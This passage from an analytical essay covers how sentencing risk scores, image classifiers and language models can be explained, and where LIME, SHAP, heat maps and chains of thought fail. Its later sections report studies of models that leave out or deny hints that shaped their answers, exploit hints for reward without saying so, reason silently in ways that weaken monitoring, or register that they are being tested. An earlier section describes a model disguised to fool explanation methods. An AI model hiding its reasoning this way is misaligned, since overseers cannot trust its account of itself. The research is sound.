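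A minority of states, including California and New York, ask instead whether the relevant field generally accepts the method. Washington also uses this test, and in 2024 a judge there refused to let Joshua Puloka, a murder defendant, show the jury a phone video sharpened with AI software. Specialists in forensic video did not accept the technique, which adds detail the camera never recorded. A lawyer who offers such material should at least keep the original file and a note of the tool, its version, the settings and the output, because MacKenzie and Wallace treat each of these as part of the chain of custody.

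Rule 702 governs witnesses, which leaves a gap when a party offers a program's output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who merely typed in the data. Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would make such output meet the same reliability requirements as an expert's testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took public comments until February 2026, but it is not in force. A new rule has to pass several judicial committees and the Supreme Court and then go before Congress, so Rule 707 could not take effect through the normal process before December 2027. Even if adopted, it would not apply to risk scores at sentencing. Some lawyers might also take the rule as permission not to call an expert, which would leave the other side with no expert to cross-examine.

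### When the judge has good reasons of her own

*Loomis* comes close to accepting the argument that a judge who gives sound reasons of her own need not explain the COMPAS score, because the law requires her reasons. On this argument, if the crime was serious and the defendant broke the terms of his last three probations, those facts justify prison whatever COMPAS calculated, and an appeal court can check them without knowing how the software weighs its inputs. Similarly, film of a crew raising a launch tube can verify a military target however the software found it.

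Relying on the judge's written reasons works if she would have given the same reasons without the score. Suppose she opens a file and first sees a score of 8. She then reads that the defendant has had four jobs in two years and moved house twice, and she writes that his life is unstable and he would do badly under supervision. If she had first seen a 2, she might have taken the same facts as signs of a man looking for better work. Suppose also that the score was 8 because a clerk had entered someone else's arrests. The appeal court finds nothing wrong with her written reasons because they contain no false statement, even though the clerk's mistake led to the defendant's imprisonment.

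Something similar may have happened in Houston, where teachers received both a value-added score and a rating of their classroom work that was supposed to be independent of it. The union alleged that the district made supervisors match the rating to the score. The district denied this, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found enough evidence for a genuine dispute. If the union was right, a principal could have dismissed a teacher for poor lessons and cited a supervisor's rating as evidence, even though the poor rating came from the secret software.

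The defence can't answer a score unless it knows what the score was based on. Everything else a judge reads also influences her, including the prosecutor's adjectives, but nobody demands an explanation of those because the defence hears the prosecutor and can answer him.

A judge's later statement that the score made no difference does not settle the matter either. Loomis's judge may well have been right about himself, but he never had to choose the sentence without COMPAS in front of him. There is also some tension between approving scores because they give judges useful information and upholding a sentence because the score carried, in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's words, "little or no weight".

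A judge could find out more reliably by writing down a provisional sentence and her reasons before she looks at the score. If she changes nothing afterward, her reasons can stand alone. If she changes the sentence, she should say what in the defendant's record produced the score and why that deserved weight. Abrahamson wanted something close to this in every case, with judges discussing the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, though she admitted that trial courts are short of time. The precaution would also have to start before the judge gets the file, because a probation officer who has just seen a score of 8 may describe those four jobs differently.

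## Methods that explain scores and classifications

If a risk tool just adds up points, as Mr Hall's did, a judge can see exactly what in a defendant's record produced the score. Image-recognition software and some risk tools are too complex for that, so researchers have developed methods that estimate what influenced a model's output. These methods all address only the third of the user's five questions: what in this case moved the output.

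### Counterfactual explanations

Software finds counterfactual explanations by trial and error. One such explanation is that Mr Hall would have been in the medium band with one fewer missed date. The software changes an input and runs the model again, trying different changes until the output crosses a threshold. It then reports the smallest change that was enough. The officer who masked the lorry's lifting arm did much the same by hand.

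Counterfactuals are the easiest explanations to check, because anyone who can run the model can make the change and look at the result. But a single score usually has several counterfactuals. Hall had 8 points and needed 6 to reach the medium band. He would also have had 6 if he had been 25 or older, or without his other open case. All three statements are true, but his lawyer could not have used the one about his age. With a tool this simple, the officer can list every change that would have been enough on its own.

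The altered case also has to be realistic. Software that searches without constraints may report that a 20-year-old man would have scored lower if he had spent fifteen years in the same job. Covering a lorry's lifting arm with a grey square creates a similar problem, because the model may be reacting to the square, which no real lorry has. The method requires access to the model, so a defendant who has only his own score can't find out how a different answer would have changed it.

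### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) changes many things at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced it in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and it works as follows:

1. The software divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a report or patches of a photograph.
2. It makes a large number of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts missing. A missing patch turns grey.
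3. It runs the model on every copy and records the scores.
4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more the copy resembles the original.
5. It looks for a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few parts, that comes close to the model's scores, especially on the heavily weighted copies.

The software picks the formula g that minimizes the sum of π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where z is an altered copy of the picture, f(z) is the model's score for it, g(z) is the formula's score, and π(z) is the weight. For the lorry, the result might be that the tube added 0.35 to the launcher score and the arm added 0.30. These numbers come from the simple formula, which approximates the model only for pictures very like this one, so even the lorry parked next to it would need a new formula.

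Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program correctly classified 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing. A few LIME explanations showed that it was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism. The accuracy figure did not reveal the fault because the test posts had the same headers. This is good evidence against relying on accuracy figures alone.

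The method has limits that its inventors admit. If the model's behaviour changes abruptly even among very similar cases, there may be no weighted sum that describes it faithfully. The choice of parts can also hide the cause. For example, if a model labels sepia photographs "retro", removing patches will not reveal that it is responding to the colour of the whole picture. And because the copies are random, running LIME twice can produce two different explanations. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) found LIME 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent from one run to another than SHAP, the method described next. An officer should therefore run LIME several times before sharing the result.

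### Shapley values and the choice of comparison group

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among the players according to what each contributed. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies them to models in a method called SHAP. The players are the model's inputs, and the winnings are the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output for a reference group.

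Suppose a model predicts reoffending from prior arrests and age, and its average prediction for a reference group of all the county's defendants is 20 per cent. When the software combines one defendant's arrests with the ages of people in that group, the average prediction rises to 35 per cent. When it combines his young age with their arrests, the average is 30 per cent. With his own arrests and age, the prediction is 60 per cent.

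Adding the arrests first raises the prediction by 15 points, from 20 to 35. Adding them after age raises it by 30 points, from 30 to 60. Neither order is more correct, so the method takes the average, 22.5 points, as the arrests' contribution. Age adds 10 points if it comes first and 25 if it comes second, an average of 17.5. The two contributions add up to 40 points, the full difference between 20 and 60.

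With more inputs, the software averages over every order in which it could add them. The share of input i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where n is the number of inputs, S is any set of the others, |S| is the number of inputs in that set, and v(S) is the average prediction when only the inputs in S keep this defendant's values. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Ten inputs can come in more than 3.6 million orders, so most software estimates the average from a sample.

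Now suppose the software compares the same man with young defendants only, whose average is 30 per cent. He is as young as they are, so the software attributes none of the difference to his age and all 30 points to his arrests. If a third analyst compared him with people who have a similar arrest record, the software would attribute the whole difference to his age.

| Reference group | Starting risk | Points for arrests | Points for young age | Final risk |
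|---|---|---|---|---|
| All defendants | 20% | 22.5 | 17.5 | 60% |
| Young defendants | 30% | 30 | 0 | 60% |
| Defendants with similar arrests | 35% | 0 | 25 | 60% |

All three rows are correct, but they could be used to make very different arguments in court. A prosecutor could say that the man's arrests account for all of his extra risk compared with other young defendants. The defence could reply that 17.5 of his 40 extra points, nearly half, come from his youth, which many judges treat as a reason for leniency. A judge who heard only one of these arguments would not know that the other was possible.

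The rows answer questions with different foils, the unstated alternatives that Miller found behind most requests for an explanation. One question is why this man is riskier than the average defendant, and another is why he is riskier than other men his age. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the reference group to fit the question. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) consider dependence on the reference group a fault only if someone fails to state the group or presents the result as the one true account. "Arrests added 22.5 points" is therefore incomplete, and a probation officer should add "compared with all defendants in the county."

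### What the shares don't reveal

Even with the reference group stated, a share is easy to misread. Young age contributed 17.5 points to the man's predicted risk. Without it, his risk would be about 35 per cent, the average prediction for his arrests at other people's ages, but a reader will probably subtract the share and conclude that it would be 42.5 per cent. Arrests alone add 15 points and age alone adds 10. Their combination adds another 15, which the method splits equally between the two.

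Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as neural networks, SHAP and similar methods cannot be guaranteed to predict the effect of changing an input better than guessing would. A positive share for an input doesn't mean that increasing it would raise the score, and a share of zero doesn't mean that the model ignores it. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets and found that SHAP was close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and other simple methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method they tried did much better on images. Their proof does not apply to a tool that adds up points, for which the shares are accurate.

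A recommended alternative to Shapley values is to run the model repeatedly with changed inputs. If the model's output can't change too sharply as its inputs change, about 20,000 runs would be enough to tell whether any of ten inputs matters, with over 90 per cent sensitivity and no false alarms. So a defendant who wants to know what would have lowered his score needs a counterfactual, and a chart of Shapley values may mislead him.

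Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only way to divide credit for a model's output among its inputs that meets three reasonable conditions, one of which is that the shares add up to the output. Vendors can therefore truthfully call Shapley values mathematically unique, but Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the proof doesn't define what it means for an input to be absent. Different definitions yield very different shares, and some give credit to inputs that the model never uses. One of these fills in a defendant's missing facts using data from people who resemble him. Younger people have had less time to be arrested, so his age affects the arrest history the software fills in, and he could be told that his age influenced a score that was calculated without it.

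Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, using four public datasets and one company's fraud cases. No version was best on every measure. They also had 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, review cases with and without the explanations. No version reliably made the reviewers' decisions more accurate, although several made the reviewers more confident.

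The way data is recorded can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* replaced exact ages with age bands without changing the model. The predicted class changed in at most 5.8 per cent of cases, but in 45 to 94 per cent, depending on the set-up, the SHAP explanation changed substantially while the class stayed the same. Two counties using the same model could therefore give similar defendants the same label but different reasons, only because one records a date of birth and the other an age band.

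### Heat maps over images

A heat map colours the parts of a picture that mattered most to the output. The simplest kind shows the gradient, which is how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Engineers need access to the model's internals to calculate it.

Gradients can miss the most important features, because once a model is almost certain, small changes to the image barely affect its score, even changes to the feature that made it certain. In an example from Sarpong and Commey, a single input raises the output from 0 to 0.993, but the gradient at that point is only 0.034. Integrated Gradients deals with this by starting from a blank image, gradually changing it into the real one, and adding up the gradients along the way. GradCAM uses a late stage of the network, where each value covers a whole region of the image, so its maps show soft blobs. Guided Backpropagation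 discards negative values as it works back through the network, and its maps are sharp enough to look like drawings.

A heat map shows which parts of a picture the model was sensitive to, but not which features of those parts it responded to. A bright patch over the lorry's tube could mean that the model responded to the tube's length, its colour or the shadow beside it. This is also why the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" in Rudin's example could look almost the same.

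### Testing whether heat maps are faithful

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that some popular heat maps had little to do with the model. The researchers took a network trained to classify photographs and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer after another, until it had lost everything it had learned. Gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should have, but Guided Backpropagation maps hardly changed. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The numbers in its maps changed, but a person could still make out the bird from the original photograph.

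In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures, so that a network could memorise them but learn nothing that applied to new pictures. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had learned to recognise it. They compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without training. A red outline around a lorry may therefore show an officer little more than the lorry's edges.

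Later work has made the verdict on Guided Backpropagation less clear. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures that contained several objects and networks trained to classify only one of them. Guided Backpropagation passed because it highlighted the right object and its maps looked different when the network was random. Presumably, a method has little else to highlight when a picture contains only one object. Sarpong and Commey treat the randomisation tests as necessary but not sufficient. That seems right for a method that passes, but a failure now needs further checking too.

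Newer methods can still have this problem. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied a version of the test to a new method, SplitLRP. After the last three layers of a network were randomised, the maps ranked the pixels in almost exactly the same order as before. By contrast, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) describes an image model designed from the start to show the contribution of each patch, and its maps did change when its weights were randomised. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger models do not reliably produce better explanations, as measured by localisation.

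Another test is to delete the highlighted region and see whether the score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), which draws its lessons from breast scans, warns that the result depends on how large the deleted pieces are and what replaces them. An officer with a heat map can still use this test by replacing the bright region with ordinary background and running the model again, then doing the same with a dull region of equal size. If the score falls about as much both times, the map has not identified a region that matters more to the score.

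A better test has a known answer. Sarpong and Commey describe one for text. Researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that reveals the label, confirm that the model uses it, and check whether the explanation method ranks that word near the top. An army could do the same with images by training a practice model on pictures in which every launcher has a white stripe. Any explanation method that fails to highlight the stripe is unfit for use on real targets.

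### When methods disagree, and when a model deceives them

Two methods may explain the same decision differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, trained a neural network to reproduce the high and low labels that COMPAS had given to 4,937 defendants, using seven facts about each. They then applied six explanation methods to the network. For 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the seven facts in broadly opposite orders for some defendants. Two experts using standard software on the same model could therefore disagree in court, one saying that a man's prior offences mattered most and his age hardly at all, and the other saying the reverse.

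When explanation methods disagree, professionals have no agreed way to choose between them. Of 25 data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed, 21 had encountered such disagreements. In a separate exercise with pairs of conflicting explanations, 86 per cent of responses came from participants who either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. The methods sometimes agree. For example, LIME and SHAP agreed closely about which patches of a photograph mattered. This is only partly reassuring, because both rely on removing patches and could make the same mistake.

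These problems can all arise without bad faith, but a vendor might also want to hide something. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built a model on COMPAS data that predicted risk purely from race, then disguised it. LIME should have listed race as the most important input for every defendant. In the first version, it listed an irrelevant input instead in every case tested. SHAP was harder to fool, but it still failed to rank race first in 84 per cent of cases in the first version and 67 per cent in the second.

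The disguised models still discriminated against real defendants. The one built to fool LIME gave the same classification as the undisguised model every time, and the one built to fool SHAP did so 91 per cent of the time. Counting how many Black and white defendants each model labelled high risk would therefore have exposed the discrimination. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a technical defence, but counting is simpler and doesn't depend on any explanation method. A court should not accept a vendor's SHAP chart as proof that a tool ignores race.

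### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black boxes. A readable model might be a points table like the one that scored Mr Hall, a short list of if-then rules, or a sum in which a separate curve sets how much each input adds. The model is then its own explanation, so there is no separate explanation whose faithfulness must be checked.

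She argued in 2019 that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, nobody would need the black box. If it doesn't match perfectly, it is wrong in some cases, and the user can't tell which. Slack and colleagues summarise her as saying that such explanations may reflect correlations rather than the calculation that took place. She adds that a judge can combine a readable score with facts that the tool lacks, such as the jail's log in Hall's case. Mistakes in the data are also easier to find with a short formula than with a secret one.

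Recidivism data show little sign that readable models are less accurate than opaque ones, which is the usual objection to them. *AI-Assisted Sentencing Modeling Under Explainability Constraints* (2026) compared a readable model with several opaque ones on 6,172 cases from Broward County, Florida, where COMPAS was in use. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who didn't. Random guessing would get 0.50. The readable model got 0.71 and the opaque ones between 0.70 and 0.72.

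The same article describes a 2018 study by Julia Dressel and Hany Farid that also used Broward County data. COMPAS correctly classified 65.4 per cent of defendants, while people recruited online, who saw seven facts about each defendant, correctly classified 62.1 per cent. A formula with two inputs, age and the number of prior convictions, did as well as COMPAS. The common comparison between those two inputs and the 137 items on the COMPAS questionnaire exaggerates the difference, because the company's formula for violent offences uses only a handful of the items. Even so, the result gives very little reason to keep the COMPAS formula secret for the sake of accuracy.

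These comparisons all come from one county, and they don't show that readable models always predict as well as complex ones. The readable models may have matched the complex ones here because no model can predict reoffending much better than this from a court file. A county can find out by testing a readable model on its own records before it buys a secret one. Courts can already get readable models, such as the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool with nine factors and published weights.

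A readable model can still be unfair. ProPublica, a news organisation, found in 2016 that among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated 44.9 per cent of Black defendants as high risk, against 23.5 per cent of white defendants. A two-line formula that uses past convictions could produce a similar gap if police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, since arrests lead to convictions. But a defence lawyer could see which line of the formula was responsible and object to it.

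Ribeiro and colleagues note that nobody can take in a model with hundreds of significant inputs, even if every weight is visible. But Rudin's argument is convincing for a typical bail decision, which involves only a dozen or so facts, and a court that prefers a black box there should have to show what it gains by using one.

### Images, sensors and the military research

Targeting software is harder to explain because a single pixel, unlike "two missed court dates", means nothing by itself. A launch tube appears in a picture as a pattern across thousands of pixels, and the pattern changes with the angle, the light and the distance. A points table for pixels would be unreadable and would not work. A table for radar returns would have the same problems, and people need training to read radar returns even as pictures.

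Engineers can make part of the process readable. One network could look for parts, such as a tube, a lifting arm and eight wheels, and a short rule could turn the parts into a label. The officer could then say that the software found a tube and an arm but only six wheels, and the commander could check each of these on the screen. They still wouldn't know how the network recognised an arm, and a model limited to parts with names may miss patterns that a less restricted one would find. The image model in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* makes a similar compromise, since it shows which patches affected its result but not what it detected in them.

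The largest military effort on these problems was the explainable AI programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran from 2017 to 2021. It paid about a dozen teams to make models easier to understand while keeping their accuracy. No single method suited every user and task. The programme's managers reported that people preferred systems that gave explanations, but that explanations improved their performance only when the task was hard enough for them to need help. Reading an explanation also took effort, which could make performance worse.

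More recent work tries to explain systems that plan. Charles River Analytics, an American contractor, is developing RELAX, which explains the choices of software that has learned tactics by trial and error. JED's *FTCN Replay* (2025) reports on user studies in which the company's scientists knew what had driven the software's decisions, so they could check whether people had understood them correctly. People who saw explanations understood the software better and were better at judging when to use it. The account comes from one of the developers and includes no figures, but checking people's answers against a known cause is a sound design that most research on explanations lacks.

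These methods are less promising for target recognition. Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who lead data science work at the Dutch defence ministry, write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that explanations of object detectors depend heavily on the model, the training data and the setting, and often get worse when the data change. The Air Force's target-recognition program lost most of its accuracy when the sensor's downward viewing angle changed. If Lindelauf and Meerveld are right, an officer who used a heat map to find out why might well find that it had become unreliable too.

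## The reasons language models give for their answers

A targeting officer who wants a heat map usually needs an engineer, but anyone who uses a language model can type "Why?" and read a fluent answer seconds later. The model writes that answer like any other text, by predicting what comes next. An accurate account of its earlier calculation would be a plausible continuation, but so would any other sensible reasons. The answer will therefore nearly always be plausible, but it may not be faithful to what produced the recommendation.

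Suppose a lawyer asks a model whether her client should settle, and mentions in passing that the client is sick of the case. The model recommends settling. When she asks why, it lists the weak evidence and the cost of a trial. Both may be good reasons, but if her remark changed the recommendation, the list leaves out the cause. She would learn more by deleting the remark and asking again in a new conversation than by asking for further reasons.

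### Chains of thought, later reasons and citations

A chain of thought is the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. This text can affect the answer because the model builds on what it has already written. Lanham and colleagues tested this by cutting the reasoning of Claude models short, or inserting mistakes into it, and checking whether the answers changed. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that the effect differed substantially from task to task. If the answer stays the same however the reasoning is changed, the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached that answer.

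A reason the model writes after its answer cannot have affected that answer. The students who named Tide and then said they liked the box gave this kind of reason.

A citation can help justify a claim about the law by pointing readers to a source that shows the claim is correct. It does not show that the source led the model to the claim, because the model may have reached its conclusion first and added the case afterward. AI research assistants that search a collection of cases before writing are less likely to invent one, but they can still cite a real case for a claim it does not support.

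### Experiments with planted hints

Researchers seldom know what influenced a model's answer, so they introduce an influence themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the answer changes to C, the hint very probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues added hints to the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In some prompts, the correct answer to every worked example was A. In others, the user suggested an answer. Hints towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote arguments for those wrong answers that almost never mentioned the hints.

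Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for outputs that reach the right result, to train "reasoning models" that write long chains of thought. In 2025 Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, with six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude's reasoning mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's 39 per cent. According to Young, reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so long reasoning is not necessarily complete. In a further experiment, models learned in training to exploit hints for reward, but their reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

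Young repeated the main test in 2026 on 12 models from nine developers, nearly all of them free to download. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced 10,276 answers. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 39.7 per cent of these answers for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did.

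The best results have improved a great deal. DeepSeek's newer model came out less than a year after R1, and its rate is more than twice the one Anthropic found for R1. Different people measured the two rates, which makes them harder to compare, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates as much as 12.9 points apart. That gap is probably too small to explain the improvement, but it is large enough to make small differences between models meaningless.

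When the hint was the user's own suggestion, the reasoning mentioned it only 53.9 per cent of the time, which is below the average. An officer who types "I think this is a launcher, do you agree?" has given the model this kind of hint. If the model agrees, he cannot count its answer as a second opinion, and there is a fair chance that the reasoning will not mention his remark.

Young also searched for words that referred to the hints and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that models suppress the information, though final answers may just be shorter and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a user whose software hides the chain of thought will miss most of the mentions.

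Asking a model directly does not reliably reveal why it gave an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning models that denied seeing any hints in a question while using one to answer it. Helpful hints may be the hardest to detect. Young summarises an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints and fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A model might therefore label a vehicle correctly because the file name contains "launcher", explain its answer by describing the vehicle's shape, and then mislabel the next vehicle because that file name gives no hint.

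*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint that changed its answer. For example, the hint might make the model reconsider an option it would have skipped, and the reasoning might then accurately explain why that option is right. Baker and colleagues, whom Young cites, make the related point that an incomplete chain of thought can still help people catch a model misbehaving. This is a fair defence of chains of thought as a warning system, but it doesn't help much when a commander asks what influenced the output, because the reasoning leaves out the hint that changed it.

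The newest models present a different difficulty because they need less written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI has found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), this trend will probably continue, because models that are better at predicting text can do more reasoning silently, and reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains. OpenAI calls its measures of these two abilities imperfect, but both suggest that written reasoning will become less useful for monitoring.

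A buyer can at least ask for the measurements. The EU's code of practice has developers report on this to the AI Office, according to Constantin's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026).

### How often legal citations are wrong

Anyone with access to a legal database can check a citation, so there are better figures for citations than for chains of thought. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting tasks to eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point up to late 2025, then looked up more than 8,000 citations. About 25 per cent of the citations from the early GPT-3.5 models led to no case or to a case with a different name. The rate fell to 1.23 per cent with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 per cent with GPT-5.1. If errors occurred independently at that rate, a brief with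 15 citations would have a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one.

Newer models also cite more cases per document, and more obscure ones, which take longer to check. Liu and colleagues found over 1,000 court filings with made-up citations, and the number is still growing.

Those rates cover only the crudest errors. Liu and colleagues counted a citation as good even if the model cited a real case for something the court never decided. A lawyer who only confirms that each case exists will also miss this kind of error.

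The AI assistants that legal publishers sell also make mistakes. Magesh and colleagues tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, counting answers that were wrong about the law and answers whose sources did not support them. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) reports the result more narrowly, as fabricated citations in 17 to 33 per cent of responses. The tests date from 2024, so they are weak evidence about the versions on sale now.

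Giving a model the relevant text reduces errors but does not eliminate them. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) found that 66.9 per cent of references to precedents were false, against 14.8 per cent of references to statutes, and that error rates fell when the researchers supplied the law. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a model had the full text of 50 judgments and only had to extract the citations, but 31 of the 264 it listed were wrong. Most of the 31 were phrases it had mistaken for recognised legal principles. An automatic filter then cut the error rate from 11.7 per cent to 0.9 per cent and discarded only 7 of the 233 correct citations.

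Checking a finished brief is harder than filtering a list. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI systems look for them. GPT-5, with search tools, caught 84.4 per cent of the bad citations, but its overall score implies that about three in five of its warnings were false alarms. It found 95.2 per cent of altered quotations and 83.2 per cent of misrepresented rulings, but only 52.8 per cent of wrong page references. Part of the trouble was that some of the cases and page numbers it needed are hard to find outside commercial databases. A lawyer could use such a checker to decide which cases to read first, but would still have to read the others.

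### Reading a model's internal activity

A model's written reasons can leave out what caused its answer, so some researchers study the calculation itself. Between reading a prompt and writing a word, a model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its many layers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers represent. Feature attribution, by contrast, estimates how much each input contributed to the output.

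One common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list of activations as a mixture of a few "features" chosen from a very large set. Researchers interpret a feature by looking at the passages where it is most active. A feature might respond to expressions of distress or to signs that the conversation is a test. But the output is unwieldy. According to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, many of them about grammar or particular words.

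Anthropic's researchers got more readable results by averaging the activations over a whole reply. In one test, the reply gave 95 instead of 88 as the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9. The ordinary features were about digits and arithmetic, while the most active averaged feature was about wrong answers to number puzzles. But averaging loses detail. Using the averaged features, a judge model could pick out the right reply from ten 74 per cent of the time, against 95 per cent with the ordinary ones.

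Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its calculation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version in *Circuits Updates*, with public code and a demonstration on a model that anyone can download.

Some tools describe a model's internal activity in sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one that starts with two copies of the model being studied. One copy learns to describe a list of activations in words, and the other learns to rebuild the list from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt list is close to the original, so a description that omits something important should score badly.

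The same training does not directly reward descriptions for being faithful, so a false detail can survive if it does not harm the rebuilding. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their findings by other methods when they used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Their findings included cases in which the model's activity represented the conversation as a test, although the model had not written that it was one.

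Even an accurate description of a model's activations may not identify what caused its answer. In the settlement case, the activations might well represent the client's weariness simply because the model had read about it, without that representation affecting the advice. To show an effect, a researcher has to change the activations or the prompt and see whether the advice changes.

In a December 2026 assessment by Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey writes that a complete account of how a model works has proved difficult, but that translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar move by Google DeepMind's team a year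 earlier, from full explanation to practical uses. A court should not accept one of these translations as proof of why a model gave its advice when the company that built the model, with full access to it, will not rely mainly on them.

### What an officer or a lawyer can get today

Most users cannot run these tools, because the tools need the model's activations, which vendors of closed models do not share. An officer on GenAI.mil or a lawyer using a commercial assistant would have to ask the vendor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released their code and trained versions of their tool for several models with public weights, so an army's engineers could run a saved conversation through one. They would get a lead to follow up, such as a sign that the model had treated an exercise as real.

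A user can run the most informative test without special access. Suppose a model recommends the northern of two supply routes, and an officer suspects that it did so because of an old report of a damaged bridge in the south. He asks the question ten times in new conversations, leaving out his own opinion. He repeats it because models choose words partly at random. He then deletes the bridge report and asks ten more times. If the model picks the northern route nine times with the report and twice without it, he can give the commander those results and add that he doesn't know what else affected the choice. This account is narrower than the explanation the model would give, but he has evidence for it.

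The test only works if the same version of the model is still available and somebody saved the full prompt, including any documents the software added to it.

### Legal justifications for strikes

Military targeting may be the most serious use of reasons written by language models. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, reported that Claude, embedded in the Maven targeting system, ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted "automated legal justifications for each strike". The article gives no source for this.

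Other accounts describe the legal function differently or do not mention it. The Decoder, relaying the *Guardian*, says that Palantir's system, not Claude, uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, also writes that the Pentagon is reportedly using AI to evaluate whether targeting is legal. Such an evaluation might only flag possible problems, without producing a written justification. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of Central Command's uses of Claude, which covers intelligence assessments, target identification and simulated battles, but not legal drafting.

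The fullest public description, CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, does not mention it either. In that account, language models let staff question the system in ordinary language, help them develop courses of action, and find patterns across thousands of detections. The only legal use it documents is a policy library for deciding what intelligence to share with allies.

It is also unclear whether Claude ranked anything. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps coordinate other parts of Maven and does not directly recommend targets. All the reports describe Claude as part of Maven during the war. Reports that software assessed the legality of strikes remain unconfirmed, and the claim that Claude drafted a justification for each strike comes from a single unsourced sentence. The Pentagon and Palantir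 have declined to comment on how Maven performed in the war, according to the Resilient Media for Democracy Observatory.

Whoever is right about Iran, current models can easily write such a text. Suppose one receives the file on the lorry under the trees and produces this paragraph:

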